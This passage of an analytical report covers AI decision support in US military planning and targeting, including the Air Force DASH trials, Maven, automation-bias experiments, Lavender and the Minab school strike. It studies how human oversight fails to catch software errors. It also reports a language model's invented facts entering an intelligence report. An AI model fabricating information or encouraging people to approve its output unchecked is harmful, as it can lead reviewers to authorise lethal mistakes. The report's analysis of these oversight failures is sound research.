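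The Air Force scored the plans. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense names the judges or says whether they knew which plans came from software. Richards and Arrington say the standard was essentially whether a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. A plan can meet that standard and still be unwise, or lose to an enemy who expected it. The error that Claude described in the second trial was due to weather, but the simulation for the third could not fully include weather, and organisers announced airfield closures and delays themselves. The 97 per cent is therefore not evidence that the tools had learned to check for cloud.

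A bigger limitation is that these percentages compare software alone with people alone, whereas decision support means people using software. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, and that her trust in the system grew. More trust is an improvement only if the tool deserves it, and a figure for how often battle managers accepted a plan that would have failed is missing. A notice reposted by BidNet Direct, apparently the call for companies to join the third trial, lists the accuracy of the team's decisions and the operator's confidence among its measures. Comparing the two would show whether people were confident when they were wrong.

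The result is a problem for anyone who relies on human oversight, because people who write a valid plan less than half the time under pressure may also fail to recognise an invalid one. Checking is often easier than planning, and an officer who couldn't have designed a route might still notice that the fuel won't last. But some checks, such as noticing that cloud will block a particular sensor, take much the same knowledge as choosing the right weapon.

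### Twenty people and two thousand

In exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to practise the targeting cycle, first in simulations and later with live fire at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports the corps's claim that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The earlier cell, which many consider the most efficient in American history, had more than 2,000 staff.

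Probasco does not define "performance". Michael Kurilla, the general who championed the project, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting, so the comparison is probably about how much work the cell did and how fast. Her study describes how the Army and its contractors built the software, drawing on interviews and one exercise her team watched in June 2023. It gives no error rate for either cell. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the corps' analysts correctly identified objects about 84 per cent of the time in tests, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. A small cell that works quickly from the software's labels might therefore match the old one on speed but make more mistakes.

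The two headcounts may not cover the same jobs. At least 21 companies helped to develop the system, and their engineers are not among the 20. The 2,000 may include people who supported the cell from outside. The staff in 2003 were also fighting a real war, in which pilots were waiting for targets that the enemy was trying to hide.

Some of the saving probably had little to do with AI. Probasco says that without Maven, staff collect data, seek permission and match munitions by hand, and can make errors at each stage. Software that sends a request to the right officer saves time without making any judgements, so critics of language models have little reason to object to it.

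Army leaders hope that units using Maven will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to leave a target alone. If 20 people shared that work equally and each decided alone, each would make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. That may be long enough to dismiss an obvious mistake, such as a tractor labelled as a tank, but it is very little time to find out who is inside a building. The staff would be under the same time pressure as reviewers whose target list grows faster than their number.

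### A flawed plan at the Army War College

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame that Wilcox and Metcalf watched in July 2025, in which a team of staff officers at the US Army War College played through a crisis in the Pacific. The team had Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The players asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed it. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took half an hour to notice. Even then, one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

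They blame anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they hear. Anchoring can do harm even when nobody trusts the machine completely, because people who start from a plan tend to repair it instead of asking whether they need a different one. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) similarly warns that AI will produce plausible plans that hide the points where someone has to use judgement.

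A second exercise that month is harder to interpret. Students training as Army strategists drew up a policy response to a Chinese cyberattack, and their proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. The scenario didn't mention Taiwan, and only the facilitator, who had run the exercise before, noticed that neither Donovan nor the students had brought it up. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as proof that such models cannot reason about the unexpected. The exercise does show that a model won't always fill the gaps in a group's thinking, but since the students missed Taiwan too, it can't show that people reason in a way that models never could.

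Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. No comparison team played the Pacific game without Donovan, and a human planner's first idea might also have ignored resources and anchored the group. GPT-4o was more than a year old at the time, and newer models may make this mistake less often. The game adds to the Air Force trials a case in which the officers discovered the error and one of them still sided with the software.

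### Why people accept bad advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, someone follows bad advice, as the team at the War College did. In an omission error, someone overlooks a problem because the software didn't flag it. For example, a battle manager might forget about cloud because it isn't in the tool's plan.

A more accurate tool can weaken the human check on it, even when the people using it aren't lazy. Suppose a tool's plans are sound 97 times out of 100, and a careful officer spots two of the three bad plans but also objects to one in ten of the good ones. She will raise about 12 objections, and about 10 of them will be mistaken. If colleagues keep showing her that she was wrong, she will probably learn to object less. She will then be right more often on ordinary days but less likely to speak up when the software fails.

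Overall results may still be better with the software. An officer who accepts everything from this tool will approve three bad plans in a hundred, whereas the battle managers working alone in the third Air Force trial produced 52 in a hundred. Supporters can therefore accept that automation bias exists and still favour the software, but they can no longer claim that a person in the loop will catch whatever the software gets wrong.

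An experiment by two researchers at the Wharton School measured both effects. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), gave people reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and secretly controlled whether an AI assistant was right. Compared with people who had no assistant, accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong. If those effects held everywhere, advice would improve the average result as long as the AI was right a fraction p of the time, where

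25p > 15(1 − p), or p > 0.375.

An assistant could therefore be wrong more often than right and still help on average. A commander can't rely on that average if the errors are especially harmful, or if an enemy chooses when they happen. The pattern persisted when the researchers put people under time pressure. They call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", according to Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, from March 2026. However, the participants were members of the public solving puzzles, and trained staff might check more carefully in their own field.

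In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a task closer to military work, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in an imaginary security setting. Participants gave an answer, some then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Results also depended on how hard the task was and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

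This matters for how armed forces introduce the technology. In August 2026 the Pentagon added a military version of ChatGPT to the platform it offers its whole workforce, as Richards and Arrington note. If most of those users get access and a short course, many will know just enough to trust the tool too much. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already knew more or less about AI, and those people may differ in other ways too. So their curve doesn't prove that teaching an officer more would make her more careful. Their sample also represented the general public, not officers.

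### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. Between these incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). The batteries worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile barrage the designers expected, which would leave people no time to think. In Iraq, however, the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, and the batteries lacked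 complete information about which aircraft were in the sky.

Even a small error rate could kill people at this scale. Dozens of batteries were watching thousands of flights, and the board estimated that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. In two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would produce two mistakes. An exercise of ordinary size would be unlikely to reveal a fault that rare.

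Britain's Ministry of Defence held its own inquiry into the Tornado's loss. The software had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and the crew operating it had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. The crew could not know this, and if a missile had been heading for them, as they believed, waiting would have been fatal.

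Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and probably destroyed every one. But the crews' formal authority to hold fire didn't protect the pilots, because training, time pressure and missing information all pushed the crews toward firing. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to make that possible.

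### Losing the skill to check

A crew that checks software's advice well today may check it less well after years of relying on it. Emelia Probasco, who documented the 18th Airborne Corps's success with Maven, wrote about this risk in Foreign Affairs in August 2026. According to CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), her essay examines how the growing use of AI could affect human judgement as the Pentagon brings more capable systems into operations and training. Officers learn to judge plans partly by writing bad ones and hearing what is wrong with them. If a model writes the first drafts throughout an officer's early career, that officer may become a senior reviewer without this practice. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes the change as a shift from thinking to supervising outputs.

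Direct evidence about soldiers is scarce, but a study in medicine has measured how doctors perform without AI after a period of working with it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before the centres adopted AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was observational, so other changes, such as in patients or workload, may account for part of the drop. The result is still a reason for concern in an army whose staff may lose their network connection during a battle.

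AI advice might also narrow people's skills without eliminating them. A Defense One article cites a paper, co-written by Morteza Dehghani of the University of Southern California, which argues that language models make their users think more alike. Dehghani fears that experienced analysts will stop using the intuitive methods that help them find rare exceptions. The article also describes a Princeton study in which a popular chatbot tended to confirm what people already believed, making them more confident but no more accurate.

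Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was maintaining users' skills or even monitoring the effects of AI. A former senior official who had worked on AI in combat settings suggested the pace of deployment might be the reason. French admiral Pierre Vandier, NATO's commander for transformation, said people need enough oversight to criticise what AI shows them and avoid being fooled by a false presentation.

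These worries assume that people will go on needing the old skills. They will need the skills for checking the software, because an army that keeps people in charge to catch mistakes can't let them lose the ability to do so. For routine work such as formatting orders, supporters could fairly answer that most officers no longer navigate by the stars and armies manage without it.

### What training and design can change

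Supporters also reply that over-reliance results from poor training and poorly designed screens, and that both can be improved. The research partly supports this.

Practice alone does not seem to prevent automation bias. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of experiments, many about aviation. They found the bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training or instructions could not prevent it. But the content of the training matters. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey (2008) had people supervise a simulated life-support system with an automated aid. Some saw the aid fail during training, while others were only told that it might. Those who had seen it fail checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not thoroughly enough to remove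 the risk. This fits Wilcox and Metcalf's recommendation that planners break models in training before using them in operations.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that force people to think, for example by making them answer before they see the AI's advice. In an experiment with 199 people on choosing healthier meals, these designs significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing an explanation. They did not eliminate it, and people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. An army that chooses software by user ratings could therefore end up with the less safe version. Talbert's proposal to hide the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement works on the same principle, but we can infer little from a meal experiment about the size of the effect in a command post.

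The War College game suggests that a delay alone doesn't prevent anchoring. After earlier experiments, the organisers had discouraged the team from using Donovan at the outset, but the players asked it for a plan as soon as they could, and the plan still anchored them. Evidently, making people wait doesn't ensure that they commit to an idea of their own.

Contact with the developers may also help. During the Scarlet Dragon exercises, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and Probasco reports that they could quickly work on it with its developers. The corps's 90-day cycle of development and testing made this possible, but most units have nothing like it. The former official who spoke to Defense One guessed that AI companies had one or two people on site to help daily users, if any.

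The Air Force could measure all this in its own trials. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. DASH organisers could likewise plant known errors in the software's plans, give different crews different screens, and count how many errors each crew catches. This would also show whether higher confidence goes with better checking.

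### Where the answer key runs out

Even a well-designed trial of this kind needs correct answers to mark the plans against. Judges in Las Vegas can mark a plan as viable because the organisers invented the scenario and know how much fuel each aircraft has. In a war, the staff's figures may be wrong. The staff will also see the outcome of only the plan they chose, so nobody can work out afterwards what share of the rejected plans would have succeeded.

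The Air Force seems to be moving away from problems that judges can mark easily. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes Ohlund as saying that the trials are going beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" to ambiguous problems without a perfect answer. The article gives no new figures for speed or viability. Ambiguous problems are more realistic, but they will also make results like 97 per cent harder to produce or interpret, because expert judges may disagree about what counts as a good plan.

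The best tool in the third trial also depended on clean data and a working computer, and an enemy would attack both. Richards and Arrington favour smaller staffs, but they warn that spare staff help a headquarters survive a cut network link or the loss of a section chief. They want AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information but leave largely intact the part that coordinates that information and is accountable for it. They propose that the Pentagon turn one headquarters into a testbed for such a staff. Disconnecting that headquarters from its software without warning, halfway through an exercise, would show how well the remaining officers can plan without it.

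## AI-supported targeting in Gaza and Iran

Military decisions in war can't be checked against a list of correct answers, but when a strike goes badly wrong, investigators ask what the staff knew and when, and their findings reveal some of those answers. The evidence about AI-supported targeting in Gaza is mostly anonymous testimony. More evidence is available from the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 and in which American missiles hit a school on the first day.

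### Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in *‘Lavender’*, a 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine. According to the six Israeli intelligence officers he interviewed, it scored people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and at its peak it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspects. After staff checked several hundred names by hand and judged about 90 per cent correct, the army let officers use the list without thoroughly checking each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to make sure it belonged to a man.

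If these figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and one officer working at that speed could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Checking a target's sex would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a policeman or a man using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Abraham's sources mentioned both of these latter errors.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts differ more over how officers used the software's output than over whether the software existed. No outsider has inspected the software, the sample of names or any record of review times. The military has not published its definition of an error, and outsiders do not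 know how many of the people on the list it attacked.

### What Maven does and where Claude fits in

Much more is publicly known about the American system. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort drone footage with computer vision. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. Users can call up a list of targets of one kind, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. The system identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. After the strike, it reviews damage reports and produces a new list. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that commanders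 used to need eight or nine systems for this work.

Anthropic's language model Claude has been part of Maven since late 2024, but accounts of its role differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes it as scanning and summarising documents, which fits Defense One's description of the language model as an interface to Maven's other parts. According to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, Maven, partly powered by Claude, suggested and ranked targets for the Iran campaign and supplied their coordinates. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude itself with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day, but relies on earlier reports.

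The Post's account doesn't establish whether Maven's language model ranked the targets, because another part of the system could have produced the ranked list. A model that only summarises files could still influence what gets hit by leaving out the one line that casts doubt on a target. It is not publicly known whether Claude ever processed the file on the school. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and has turned to OpenAI and other companies.

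Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command, which ran the campaign. He said on 11 March that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days, but that people would always make the final decision to shoot. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in the first 38 days.

### The strike on the Minab school

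The places hit on the first day included the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, where two Tomahawk missiles struck the building and its grounds. The most detailed account of how this happened comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters spoke to officials directly involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry. It appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The officials spoke anonymously and said they could not share everything.

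As of early December, the Pentagon had not published the inquiry. Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead it, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. The general submitted a first version in April, as CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that top Pentagon officials intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but this may have little effect while the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on.

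The death toll varies with the source. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission also put the total above 150, according to the Hindustan Times. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* gives 168, but also reports the Minab prosecutor's later count of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. The Washington Post's figure of at least 175 and Cohen's figure of 182 (168 children and 14 adults) both come from Iranian state media. Other reports give 168 as the total for all victims, so somebody may have mistaken it for the number of children.

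In March, Fox News quoted a journalist who objected that only the Iranian government had confirmed a death toll. By then, Human Rights Watch (2026) had reviewed lists with dozens of names and matched some of them with details on body bags and caskets. These matches support the lists but don't establish a total.

The error began with a change to the site. The school is less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and used to lie inside its perimeter. A wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The Washington Post found that the wall was there by 2015 and separate entrances by early 2016. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

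In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and logged a note about them. But the analyst's system was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting, so the note never reached the commanders.

The database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Every entry has an agency responsible for updating it, in this case probably the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's own intelligence staff. According to The Decoder, the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

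The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dates from about 2019, when the walls, entrances and football pitch were already there, so its age can't be the whole explanation. Either nobody looked at the images closely, or the people who did saw a base because they expected one.

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how these fitted the aims of the operation. Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. The Guard's navy was a high priority for Central Command. The school was entered into Maven under its old classification, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day.

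Commanders did receive warnings, though apparently about the target data in general and not about this school. Cohen's sources say that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of them gave "expediency" as the reason. In American doctrine, target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, is optional. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official thought it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command carried out the vetting.

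A civilian-harm review might also have helped. The Biden administration had built up teams for this work after an American drone strike killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021. They map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess who is likely to be there and develop less dangerous ways to strike. Hegseth cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent across the Pentagon, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. According to officials cited by Bloomberg, no member of the team reviewed the Minab site, because of the staff cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

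Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials described this as relying too much on AI, and it's not clear why people expected it. Maven came between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews, so anyone who believed it had already checked the record had less reason to check it again.

A target normally passes intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders. Suppose each of these five had an even chance of noticing the mistake and worked independently of the others. The chance that all five would miss it is

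0.5^5 ≈ 0.03,

or about 3 in 100. But according to The New Indian Express, confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage. A lawyer who receives a file about a naval facility will consider whether it is lawful to strike a naval facility. When all the reviewers start from the same wrong entry, five reviews may be worth little more than one. Copies of a language model that share their errors have the same weakness.

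### People, software or data

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign, blame the analysts who compile target lists over many years, not AI. They say the analysts missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti thinks AI would be unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. He also notes that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while Minab was a fixed site that people had probably put on a list long before. Klare reports that officials gave the New York Times a similar account in March and called the strike "human error in wartime".

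Albergotti wrote in March, six months before Bloomberg published its account of the inquiry. His sources explain well how the wrong entry came about, but they can say less about why nobody caught it in February. AI could plausibly have found the school, but no public account shows that anyone used it to look.

The officials cited by Bloomberg describe an accumulation of small failures, including over-reliance on AI. Their account contradicts Albergotti's sources less than the headlines suggest, because relying too much on software is also a human error. The disagreement is over whether staff would have checked more carefully without Maven, and the officials have published nothing that would settle this.

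A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data, but that users of tools like Maven often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract. Even if Palantir is right about its contract, the software could have contributed to the error because of what people believed about it. The company also has former senior officers working at Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running. They were well placed to hear about such beliefs, though nobody has shown that they did.

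Under the laws of war, the attacker is responsible for checking targets, whatever its software does. Human Rights Watch notes that an attacking force must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. In September 2026, the UN mission concluded that the United States had failed in this duty, that the failure "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report.

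### Which claim the case supports

The database error had nothing to do with AI. American forces made a similar mistake in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. Minab is therefore not evidence that AI introduced errors that people would have avoided.

This case is stronger evidence against the claim that faster decisions are better. The site was not going to move, and if CNN's sources are right, commanders knew the data was old but went ahead because they were in a hurry. Supporters of the claim may reply that the military had about seven years to correct the data and still failed to do so, which suggests that more time would not have prevented the error. The 2021 Kabul strike supports this reply, since American forces watched a car for about eight hours and still misidentified the driver.

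More time with the same wrong information might have changed nothing, as on the Vincennes, but fifteen minutes with a search engine would probably have been enough to reveal the error. Staff who save time preparing lists could spend it on such searches, as Jensen hopes, but in February Central Command used the time it saved to hit more targets.

The Minab strike provides little evidence about whether Maven could understand the site. Testing this would require showing it the pictures of the football pitch and asking what the building was, and nobody is known to have done so before the strike. Maven's failure to flag a problem does not prove that it couldn't have recognised a school, but it also means that supporters can't cite Minab as a case where AI would have done better.

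As for objectivity, nothing in the published accounts suggests that fear or anger distorted the staff's judgement, as fear may have done on the Vincennes. The entry was also consistent, in that everyone who opened it saw the same wrong classification. The error was in classified records while the correct information was public, which is relevant to the claim that training on classified data will help.

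Minab is the strongest evidence against the idea that human oversight will catch what the software misses. Some staff seem to have made an omission error, taking the absence of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong. The error had a simple cause and left visible traces, but the target still got through a process that requires human approval.

### Checks added after the strike

After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies. Some targeting experts would also like software to check targets against public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder.

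Software that checks target records could save analysts time. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 targets have wrong records, and the software flags 8 of them along with 5 per cent of the 990 sound ones, or about 58 in total. If an analyst spends 15 minutes on each flagged target, the work takes about 14 hours, compared with 250 hours for all 1,000. This is a good argument for AI support, and it does not depend on making the decision itself faster.

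The analyst would find, however, that about six flags out of seven were false alarms, and might start to dismiss them too quickly. The two wrong records that the software missed may also be harder to catch than before, because Central Command's staff now have more reason to trust Maven. They already trusted it to find stale intelligence when it apparently had no tool for doing so. Published figures for missed errors and false alarms would help them judge how far to trust it, but Palantir's source gave none.

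On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. According to the commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the hearing was to examine the technology's human rights and humanitarian implications. Critics warned there that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

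Authenticating a target takes more than approving it. The officers at Central Command approved the Minab site, but to authenticate it they would have needed evidence from outside the database entry. Palantir's new tools could also miss a school if they only compare classified records with each other and the school appears in none of the records they can reach. The analyst's note of 2019 would have helped only if somebody had connected the system that held it.

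Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, also asked for investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, their letter cites both Minab and a reported incident in the Pacific, in which false information apparently generated by AI got into an intelligence report and led to an operation that the military then aborted. The material the senators released does not independently confirm either report. The two incidents would need different remedies, because better records might have saved the school, but a language model can invent facts even when every record is correct.

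### What a count of targets leaves out

Officials have described the Iran campaign largely by the number of targets hit. The first figure in the table comes from Bloomberg, the second from Central Command via the Washington Post, and the third from the White House via Klare. The averages are calculated from these figures.

| Period | Targets hit | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | more than 1,000 |
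| First 12 days | 5,500 | about 460 |
| First 38 days | more than 13,000 | about 340 |

The pace fell after the first day. The claim of 5,000 targets in one day, which Kane and Chaudhry cite, is hard to reconcile with these totals unless it means targets the software processed rather than targets American forces hit. The number of strikes can also differ from the number of targets. An Israeli official told the Post that Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets.

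None of these numbers measures the quality of the decisions. Two missiles destroyed a school in Minab that was on the approved target list, so a count of targets hit would include it as a success. The count would rise just as much if half the target records were wrong. It also excludes reviewers' decisions to reject targets, which may have been some of their best, and doesn't show whether destroying the approved targets brought the United States closer to its aims.

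We also can't infer the error rate from the known mistakes. The UN mission examined one other American strike from the first day of the war, which killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd. Cases like these come to light because many people died. If American forces destroyed an empty warehouse in the belief that it was an arms depot, there might be nobody to report the mistake. The White House called all 13,000 targets legitimate, but the New York Times and other media reported the destruction of civilian facilities.

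Analysts could learn more from a random sample. They could pick 300 of the 13,000 targets, gather fresh intelligence on each and count how many matched their database entries. If 1 per cent of all the entries (about 130) were wrong, the sample would contain three of them on average.

The military already does part of this for single strikes through battle damage assessments. The first two stages establish basic facts, such as whether the strike hit and damaged the intended target. In the third stage, analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to determine what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. Cohen's sources say this stage almost always follows a noteworthy strike, but by early July nobody had ordered it for Minab. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace the third stage. Central Command had meanwhile allowed only a handful of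 officers to see what service members told the investigators, although commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran could have used that information to avoid another mistake.

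## Whether training on classified data removes the weaknesses

The American armed forces have a great deal of unpublished knowledge, and supporters of AI decision support want language models to learn from it. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans for companies such as OpenAI and xAI to train military versions of their models on classified data, in data centres accredited for secret work. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarises the report, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance.

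Until then, language models on classified networks had used secret documents to answer questions but had not been trained on them. Under the plan, training on surveillance reports and battlefield assessments would change a model's weights. The Pentagon intended to start with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the trained models performed.

Public reports up to early October 2026 don't show whether this training has begun. The steps officials have announced concern access to models instead. Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*, citing Reuters, reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told company executives in February that the military wanted advanced models on both classified and unclassified networks. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports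 that the versions of ChatGPT and Grok added to the Pentagon's workforce platform in August are authorised only for sensitive but unclassified data, so their addition doesn't show whether models are being trained on classified data.

### What supporters hope to gain

Brandon Stackpole, who manages a US Army programme for classified communications, makes the supporters' case in AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*. He compares a general model to a brilliant graduate who doesn't know the military's secrets or speak its language. In his scheme, developers first use unclassified military texts to teach the model the field's vocabulary and the form of a briefing. They then train it on a network with no internet connection, using classified material such as the real capabilities of a rival's navy. Finally, analysts with security clearances correct and rank its answers.

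Military vocabulary does cause problems for language models. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, Ruiz and Sell (2024) recall that their Army research centre used a small open model to summarise documents on classified networks during a large experiment. The model often did well, but its output got worse when the text was full of jargon and technical descriptions of equipment.

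Classified archives also contain cases that the public has never heard of, including many crises that ended quietly. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military* suggests that a model trained on these archives could give more detailed answers about similar situations.

Supporters also want models that refuse fewer requests. Commercial developers train their models to turn down many questions about weapons and violence, which are everyday subjects in a military headquarters. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's military contract that calls for "minimal refusal rates". Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, obtained the document through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. OpenAI says this was a draft, it rejected the wording, and the signed contract doesn't contain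 it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but hours later told The Intercept to disregard this. The clause is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, but only weak evidence that OpenAI agreed to provide them.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

Fine-tuning starts with examples, often questions paired with good answers. The model reads the question and the answer so far, and gives every possible next token a probability. A formula called the loss measures how badly it predicted the token that really comes next. The usual loss is

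L = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the right token. Suppose an example says that Class V supplies are ammunition, and the model gives "ammunition" a probability of 5 per cent. The loss is about 3.0. If the probability rises to 60 per cent, the loss falls to about 0.5.

The training software then works out how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version,

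new weight = old weight − η × slope,

where the slope is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and η is the learning rate, a small number that the developers choose. One step changes very little, but the software repeats it over batch after batch of examples.

Nobody writes a rule such as "Class V means ammunition" anywhere in this process. Training only makes some answers more likely than others. If a model is choosing between two answers and scores the right one higher by s, the probability of the right answer is

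p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

A lead of 3 in score gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of about 95 per cent, and a lead of 7 gives it about 99.9 per cent, but no finite lead gives 100. Even if the software always picks the answer with the higher score, rewording the question changes the scores, and the wrong answer may then score higher. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model very likely to follow a rule without guaranteeing that it will.

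The same weights also help produce the model's answers on every other subject, so a change that improves its answers about ammunition can affect what it writes about fuel or about subjects unrelated to the Army.

### When a record changes

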